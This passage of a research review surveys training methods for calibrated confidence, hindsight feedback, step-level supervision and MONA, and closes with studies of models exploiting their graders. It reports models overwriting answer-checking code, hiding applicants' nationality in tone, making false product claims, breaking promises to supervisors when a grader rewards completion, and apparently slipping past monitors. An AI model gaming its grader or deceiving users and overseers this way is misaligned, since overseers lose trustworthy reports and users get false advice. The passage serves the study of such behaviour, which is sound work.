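Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might well prefer this to a guess that is right one time in five. It counts as reward hacking here because the researchers wanted the model's best attempt and an honest confidence, and their grader marked "Unknown" as wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which behaviour is better when information is missing. Inventing a false answer and labelling it 0% would be worse than either, and accuracy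 figures alone don't show whether a model is doing that or admitting ignorance.

They also compared rewards that all favour honesty but differ in whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. As the rewards became harsher on overconfidence, the trained models generally became less overconfident. This held across datasets and models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to put its answers in the required format. Right-or-wrong grading produced the most overconfident models.

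However, a reward that a model cannot profitably game may still train it badly. One scheme, which penalizes overconfidence harshly, meets every condition in Tan and colleagues' proof. Yet it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1% and on medium ones from 39.4% to 22.6%. The proof rules out any incentive to answer wrongly at the optimum, so the loss probably came from how the model learned. With the RLCR reward, accuracy was much higher, at 51.1% on the easy problems and 38.0% on the medium ones.

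### Training a model to decline

A confidence figure is useful only if it informs a decision, and under Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule it determines whether the model answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training problem, they drew a random threshold t, told the model to answer only if its confidence was above t, and set the penalty for errors according to t.

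The training did not work. The model refused about as often whatever threshold the prompt contained. It refused too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1, where only certainty would justify answering. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the reward too noisy for the model to learn a consistent policy.

They then split the task. The model always answers and states its confidence, and a program withholds the answer if that confidence is below the user's threshold. Their reward combines all the thresholds and has the same formula as RLCR. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the results were:

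| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The confidence reward lowered the model's confidence scores, and the rise in AUROC shows that the scores also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues also took confidence estimates from the critic, the network that predicts reward during training. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance of success. Its prediction at the end of each answer had a calibration error of only 0.06 on BeyondAIME, lower than that of any of the stated confidences. Right-or-wrong training can therefore produce a good estimate of the chance of success without teaching the model to report one.

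The critic was less useful for locating mistakes. Its estimate fell when the model ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it. Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence in each step and used the lowest number as its confidence in the whole answer. This gives the model a reason to assign its lowest number to the step most likely to be wrong. With GPT-5 judging each step, the method reduced the calibration error for steps from 0.46 to 0.26, although training used only the final answers.

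Wu and colleagues next tested the model, trained only on mathematics, on obscure factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Accuracy stayed at about 6%. The critic transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.67. The researchers conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge.

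The figures support a weaker version of that claim. If a program withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, the study's measures imply that at least 40% of the trained model's responses would still be wrong answers that reached the user. The untrained model's share would be about 80%, so the training would keep many errors from reaching the user. But a model that is wrong 94% of the time should hardly ever state a confidence above 50%.

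### Asking for confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR and a version of Wu and colleagues' method, and found a larger loss of accuracy than in the original experiments. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on mathematics was 56.9% after RLVR and 54.8% after either RLCR or Wu and colleagues' method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLCR reduced it from 59.5% to 52.1%.

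In their own method, the model also outputs a second confidence score, for whether its reasoning is sound. The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty. This penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidence scores when the answer is right, and to the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. It is meant to discourage high confidence in answers reached by doubtful steps.

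This recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% for the Qwen model and 56.7% for the Llama model. It also improved calibration. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.50 after RLVR, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC.

Part of that improvement may come from a built-in push towards modesty. Adding both of Lee and Lee's penalties to the RLCR reward, each with a weight of 1 for illustration, moves the best stated confidence from p, the true chance of being right, to

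p / (1 + p(1 − p)),

which is always lower than p unless p is 0 or 1. A model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 40%. This would reduce the calibration error of an overconfident model even if its judgement did not improve.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this explanation. On unfamiliar tasks its AUROC was 0.53 before training and 0.54 after either RLCR or RL-ARC, so its confidence remained almost useless for picking out wrong answers. The results for the newer Qwen3-8B support the method more strongly. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.76 with RLCR and 0.83 with RL-ARC. A uniform reduction in confidence could not produce this difference, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the answers. On unfamiliar tasks the difference was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.66 for RLCR and 0.69 for RL-ARC.

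### Using internal features as the reward

All these methods need an answer key, which long factual answers do not have. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, instead trained a model with a reward read from internal activity. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and they used Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their method, RLFR, has four steps:

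1. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searches the web and labels the claims in a set of Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated.
2. Small networks called probes learn to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity.
3. When a probe flags a claim during training, the policy must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a reply.
4. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded. That estimate, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, is the reward.

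Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. These gains require the probes to keep running while the model is in use. With the same monitoring and the ability to insert its own corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Training therefore helped, but it only slightly reduced the model's tendency to make false claims.

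The probes also missed many of the policy's hallucinations, catching 56% in one breakdown. Of those caught, the policy properly corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

Prasad and colleagues checked for several side effects. The trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, although accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

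Training against a probe could also teach a policy to produce internal activity that the probe scores highly, without improving the text. To guard against this, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's replies. The policy could still learn to write replies that mislead the frozen copy. Gemini graded the final results separately, which is a useful check, but it had also supplied the probes' labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, that error would affect both the reward and the evaluation.

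The researchers sampled up to 256 replies to each flagged claim and chose among them using either the probes, which read Gemma's internal activity, or Gemma's written ratings of its own replies. At 256 samples, the replies chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. As with Wu and colleagues' critic, a simple network could extract information about correctness that the model's own statements did not convey.

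### Use by developers and in benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' study has the closest connection to a large developer, since several of them work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. But they trained a small open model, and their results don't show that ByteDance uses the method in its products.

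A model's behaviour is also weak evidence about how its developer trained it. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on BeyondAIME rose with stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly varied with it for the other large models they tested. A confidence reward could have produced this difference, but so could many other training choices.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated their argument that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing. Artificial Analysis, a prominent evaluation company, uses a different kind of scoring in AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged. A score of 0 means the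 model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. If the gain and the loss are equal, this is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of one half, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index (version 5.0), according to a breakdown by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. The larger accuracy part still rewards guessing, since an extra guess can only raise it.

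The lowest hallucination rates have fallen. In April 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. On a later list, which uses a revised version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. But a model can also get a low rate by refusing most questions, so readers need to consider accuracy too. In June, the lowest rate on the list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

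## Experiments on when feedback arrives and what it judges

A confidence reward needs a grader who can tell immediately whether an answer is right. Advice about what to buy or study is harder to grade because its quality depends on what happens after someone follows it. Developers can judge such advice right away or wait for its results. They also have to choose whether to judge each step of a task or only its outcome, and when during training to make corrections.

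### Advice that only sounds helpful

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot that falsely claims two of them do may get a better rating than one that admits none does, because the customer hasn't bought anything yet. Training on these ratings reinforces the false claim. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) applies the same reasoning to RLHF generally, and *Position* (2026) lists agreeing with users and validating their framing among the habits that single-session ratings encourage.

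Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main task, a customer with one firm requirement consults the chatbots of two online stores. The chatbots can see each product's features, but the customer can't. The customer decides whether to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and a rater who has seen that outcome picks the better store. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices. In the comparison condition, the rater chooses before seeing any outcome.

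The researchers measured how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

With immediate feedback, a Llama-2-7B chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score was −0.71. At least 71% of the customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the customers' score rose to 0.18.

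Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants picked questions from a menu, read prepared replies, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
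|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

The participants didn't spend their own money or live with what they bought. They evaluated only the finished chatbots, and a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the training judgements. In a separate check, that model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. But with only ten scenarios, a model with a true agreement rate of 74% would still match the majority in all ten about one time in twenty.

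### What the simulation has to get right

The simulator can predict the outcome without reading the conversation, so the chatbot can't affect the prediction with optimistic wording. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the facts. But a consistent error could reward bad advice. For example, if a simulator treated products as having any feature their descriptions omit, the chatbot would be rewarded for recommending products with vague descriptions.

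A fairly weak simulator was good enough in the shopping task. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, the customers' average score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. However, the outcome in this task depends mostly on whether one product has one feature, and the consequences of career advice are much harder to simulate.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from ending a simulation early. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

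γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound does not cover errors within the simulated steps, which may accumulate as the simulation gets longer.

Simulating the user is also difficult. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can look reasonable but leave out what is needed to reproduce their behaviour. Its method simulates a conversation from the description, compares this with the real one, and revises the description, which requires records of what real users did.

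Hindsight can also be incomplete. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 model qualified, although a $770 model did too. A customer who buys the $950 model and finds that it has adjustable racks has no reason to complain. "Partial hindsight" reveals little about the products the customer didn't buy, so feedback based on it may still reward a chatbot for hiding them.

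### Judging steps or only results

Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, and process supervision gives feedback on the steps that led to it. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, outcome supervision doesn't show which step was at fault. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is called credit assignment.

Uesato and colleagues proposed step-level feedback for mathematical word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of feedback, then had each model choose the best of 500 finished solutions to a problem. The model trained on step labels made the best choices, regardless of the amount of training data. The comparison did not test whether step labels also improve the policy that writes the solutions.

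Part of process supervision's advantage came from the fact that checking only final answers accepts bad reasoning that happens to end correctly. When Lightman and colleagues instead used a large model trained on step-by-step feedback to judge whole solutions, outcome supervision improved but still did worse than process supervision.

Theorists disagree about how much harder it is to learn from outcomes than from feedback on each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) proves that assigning credit from outcomes gets exponentially harder as the chain of steps lengthens. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that outcome supervision is not inherently harder, but its guarantees depend on how well the data cover the relevant situations and actions. Good coverage may be difficult to get for long tasks.

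Step rewards can also favour a wrong solution over a correct one. Suppose a grader gives one point for each valid step and three for a correct answer. A correct five-step solution earns 8 points, while a wrong ten-step solution with nine valid steps earns 9. The general condition for avoiding this, given in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), is that every action that is best for the total process reward must also be best for the outcome.

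One way to meet the condition is potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to the outcome reward. The designer gives each position a score Φ for how promising it looks, with Φ = 0 at the end. The added reward for each step is the change in Φ. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the added rewards sum to −Φ(start) whichever path the solution takes. They can therefore guide learning without changing which solution is best.

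*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* reaches a related conclusion about step rewards estimated from outcomes. Rewarding a step by its advantage, meaning how much it improves the expected result, is safe in theory, but rewarding it by the expected result itself may not be. Under the second method, a solution that stays at an 80% chance of success for ten steps would score 8 points, while one that succeeds in two steps could score at most 2.

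### Whether step feedback rules out shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that process supervision does more than help with credit assignment. They claim that it excludes shortcuts that outcome supervision allows. Their argument has three parts:

1. If a shortcut predicts the reward so well in training that genuine reasoning adds nothing, and is much easier to learn, outcome supervision will tend to produce the shortcut.
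2. More data of the same kind won't help. If the shortcut works on a share η of problem types and has an average loss of at least δ on the rest, the overall loss is at least (1 − η)δ.
3. If the shortcut can't produce valid steps, a grader who checks every step will make it unprofitable.

The red and blue boxes meet the first part's condition on prediction, but size and colour predict the choice equally well, so the result depends on which is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues assume that shortcuts are easier to learn, and acknowledge that their argument is weaker where this is false. The condition also fails if the shortcut gives wrong answers to enough of the problems in the training data.

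The third part assumes most of what it sets out to prove. Some shortcuts can produce valid steps. A model that recognises a textbook problem may recall the whole worked solution, and every step would pass even if the model couldn't solve a slightly different problem. The theorem's stated objective is also flawed. It is to maximise the mutual information between steps and their grades, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. If every step is valid, the grades never vary and the mutual information is zero. The proof mostly uses a more sensible objective, the probability that each step passes.

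Chen and colleagues took 472 problems from the MATH benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. A model that reverts to the usual rules will get such problems wrong.

| Model | Feedback | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
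| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The differences under altered rules are large and consistent, but their cause is unclear. Chen and colleagues give few details of how they trained the models and don't say whether the step feedback covered problems with altered rules. If it did, the models trained with step feedback may have had more relevant practice. They also report no results for a model without either kind of training. Since models learn the usual order of operations in pretraining, the experiment can't show that outcome rewards created the shortcut.

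The researchers also used a simple classifier to look for the altered rule in the models' internal activity. It identified the true operation only about as often as chance in the models trained on outcomes, but did much better in the later layers of those trained on steps. These results come from one run per model, and the chance-level result is hard to reconcile with the outcome-trained Qwen2.5-7B solving 43.6% of the altered problems. The model may have represented the rule in a form the classifier couldn't detect.

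*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports a more favourable view of outcome rewards. It considers a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a piece of reasoning leads to the right result, and earns a reward only for a correct prediction. If the prediction depends on which steps are valid, the thoughts have to contain information about the steps. The proof gives a minimum amount of this information, which can be written as

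H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome D given the input R, the second is the uncertainty left by the model's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the correctness of every step, Y, were known. If the first term is 1 bit, the error rate is 10% and the third term is 0.1 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. A shortcut in the input shrinks the first term, which can remove this guaranteed minimum. The two papers therefore lead to the same conclusion, that outcome rewards are least reliable where a shortcut predicts the result.

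### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

Judging every step still leaves some incentives that come from results. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early step for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to use one step to make a later reward easier to get.

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent this called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, and training reinforces the step based only on that score. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

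In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass. MONA used the same rewards but didn't reward the model's test-writing for the program's later success. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

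In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

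Systems trained with MONA miss strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because of this limitation. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply.

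Liang and colleagues use hindsight to try to prevent those single-step exploits. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight is also risky, because feedback based on results can reward a plan that the overseer doesn't understand. To test this in the loan task, they had a frozen copy of a model finish the task after each summary, then scored the summary on the result. The model again learned to pass on nationality through tone. But the automatic score in their test favoured decisions based on nationality, whereas a human rater who saw the outcome and knew how the decision was made might object.

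MONA also depends on having a good overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small grid game from the original paper, where an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced that overseer with a learned one, the best agent was never seen to cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to behave as intended.

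### Two errors that cancel

A made-up example shows how these methods assign credit. In the fourth step of a ten-step solution, a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 instead of 56. It then correctly works out that it needs to add 19. In the eighth step, it writes 54 + 19 = 75 instead of 73. The second mistake cancels the first, because 56 + 19 = 75, so the final answer is correct.

| Method | 7 × 8 = 54 | 54 + 19 = 75 | Other eight steps |
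|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval by a rater who skims | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Check of the final answer | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Hindsight, after the answer works in practice | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Check of each step | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| Change in the chance of success | Penalty | Reward | Little change |
| MONA, if the overseer checks the arithmetic | No credit | No credit | Credit |

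The fifth row uses the advantage as the step reward. Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer is 80% before the first error, 10% after it, and 95% after the second. The first error then gets a reward of −0.70 and the second gets +0.85. A reward estimated from outcomes can therefore locate the first mistake but reinforce the second, because the second mistake raised the chance of a right answer.

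A grader who checks each step still has to combine the scores. Adding them might give 8 out of 10, which suggests a nearly sound solution, while multiplying them gives 0 if any step scored 0. *The Critical Horizon* recommends multiplying when one error invalidates the whole chain, as in a proof.

Waiting for the outcome would not help here, because the answer is right. It can make a judgement more accurate when advice looks good at first and fails later, as in the shopping task. But the longer a grader waits, the more steps may have contributed to the result, which can make it harder to assign credit to any one of them.

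*HINT-SD* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem for agents that work through many steps. After a run fails, an analyser identifies a step that contributed to the failure and writes feedback for it. Training on the selected steps worked better than the alternatives tested, and giving the same feedback from the start of the run was less effective. The method depends on the analyser identifying the right step. It also needs a failed run to analyse, which the arithmetic example would not provide.

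### Correcting a model early or late

When developers make a correction during training could matter too. An early correction might stop a faulty rule from forming, but later training might undo the correction. A late correction can target a fault developers have already observed, but by then the model may rely heavily on the faulty rule.

Few experiments apply the same correction at different stages of training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, is the first systematic study of when to introduce safety measures in pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. They trained another model only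 on safe text throughout.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. But starting at 0% worked best with a generation method that avoids text the model associates with a warning marker. The evidence on whether the effects last is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, starting at 20% to 60% worked best after further training on mathematics, but according to a figure caption, starting at 0% or 20% did.

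The study also doesn't separate timing from quantity. A model that started receiving the added material at 0% of training had it available for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% had it for only the last 240 billion. A cleaner comparison would give each model the same amount at different times. Because the study changed the training text rather than a reward, it can't show when to correct a reward model or a policy.

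Sam and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which small language models that learned from human preferences during pretraining produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned afterwards. That favours early correction, but correcting once may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues reweighted preference pairs, it helped only if they kept updating the pairs' weights.

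## Experiments on models that exploit their graders, and on automated repair

Most of the corrections described so far try to reduce the reward for following a faulty rule. In CoinRun, for example, placing the coin elsewhere lowers the reward of an agent that only runs right. This approach can fail if a model has learned about its grader, the person or program that scores its output. Such a model can adapt its behaviour to each new grader while still following the same underlying rule of doing whatever the grader rewards.

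### Tricks and beliefs about the grader

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It can be a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may write excellent code if it believes the grader rewards excellent code.

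The robot choosing between boxes shows why this matters for correction. The pair with the large blue box exposes a robot that goes by colour, but a robot that picks whichever box it thinks the annotator prefers gets that pair right. As long as it predicts the annotator well, no correctly labelled pair can lower its reward. It behaves like a robot that goes by size unless the annotator is absent or mistaken, or it has a false belief about what the annotator wants.

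Penalties may therefore change only what a reward-seeker believes about its grader, but direct evidence is still limited. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which training against misbehaviour generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

There is better evidence that some models attend to graders. Højmark and colleagues asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but on tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs.

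A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research instead compare two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the grader. They chose this method because a model told the grader's preference in the prompt may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. When they tried such a prompt with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user's way.

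They call their method Contrastive SDF, where SDF stands for synthetic document finetuning. It has three steps:

1. Choose a feature with two mutually exclusive options, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code, and two authorities, such as the grader and the users.
2. Describe an invented world in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. These describe what the authorities want but not how AI models respond, since a model might simply imitate the response.
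3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and the other on documents with the preferences reversed, then compare how often they use each option on the same coding tasks.

For a feature f, the measure is

gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the users. The documents must put the authorities in conflict. In early trials with documents about only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style because the documents said EU law required it. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law.

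A rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues report many of their results in log-odds. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 98% to about 98.7%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5.

### Checking the measure

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for an ordinary model, so Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority the copy had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users.

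They point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader, and that the user-pleasing copy had learned its role least well. The extra training still shifted that copy's gap towards users, so a change in the gap may be more informative than the sign of a single gap.

As a second check, they tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had independently trained to reward-hack. They measured how often the models built lists with a compact expression instead of a loop, and averaged the gap over three opposing authorities.

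| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's judgement that this model had learned reward hacking less strongly. The result for gpt-oss-120b is also hard to explain as a narrow habit of cheating on tests, because that habit would not by itself lead a model to write lists the way a grader prefers.

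### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning trained capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps could have grown too.

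Another experiment tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

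| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. A developer who saw only the fall to 9% might conclude that the model had become honest, when in both conditions it was doing what it believed the grader rewarded. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

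The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task, but smaller and mixed on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma and on a set of longer programming exercises. The models sometimes failed to recall the documents, which may have hidden some reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that something else about the grader documents made them more persuasive. All four checkpoints come from one training run, and the findings do not describe the released o3, which had further training.

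### Penalising exploits during training

A developer could try to catch exploits while the model is still learning them. Researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model replace the code that checked its answers. Before training, the model tried to replace that code in 0.09% of answers. With no intervention, it discovered the flaw within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

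The researchers added a monitor that flagged suspected exploits, then either penalized flagged answers or excluded them from training. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced exploitation to about zero and exclusion reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than models trained in the ordinary way on problems without the flaw. The researchers did not expect this result and could not fully explain it.

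Real monitors make mistakes, and the size of the penalty then becomes important. In this experiment, a successful exploit earned 3.5 points, an honest but wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is still more than an honest failure. If the monitor catches a share c of exploits, the penalty must exceed 3/c to remove this advantage, or about 3.3 points at 90% and 4.3 at 70%. But a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an innocent answer. If it wrongly flags 30% of correct answers, a penalty of 4.3 points costs them about 1.3 points on average.

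One of the three runs with a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty learned to exploit the flaw. A probe that read the model's internal activity was only about 80% accurate, yet it prevented exploitation in all three runs when combined with a penalty. Its mistakes may have been less harmful. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught most exploits. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave protection, but significantly reduced programming ability. When training ignored those answers instead of penalizing them, two of three runs learned the exploit.

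Monitors also became less accurate, by about 16 percentage points on average, during the runs in which exploitation became common. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few such runs to show that the models had learned to evade the monitors, but a monitor that affects reward is part of the grader, so a model can also gain reward by exploiting what the monitor misses.

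### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward in place and changes the instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models with prompts that explicitly requested the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that works only on the test cases provided. They then removed the request when testing the models. The idea is that the model learns to misbehave on request rather than in general.

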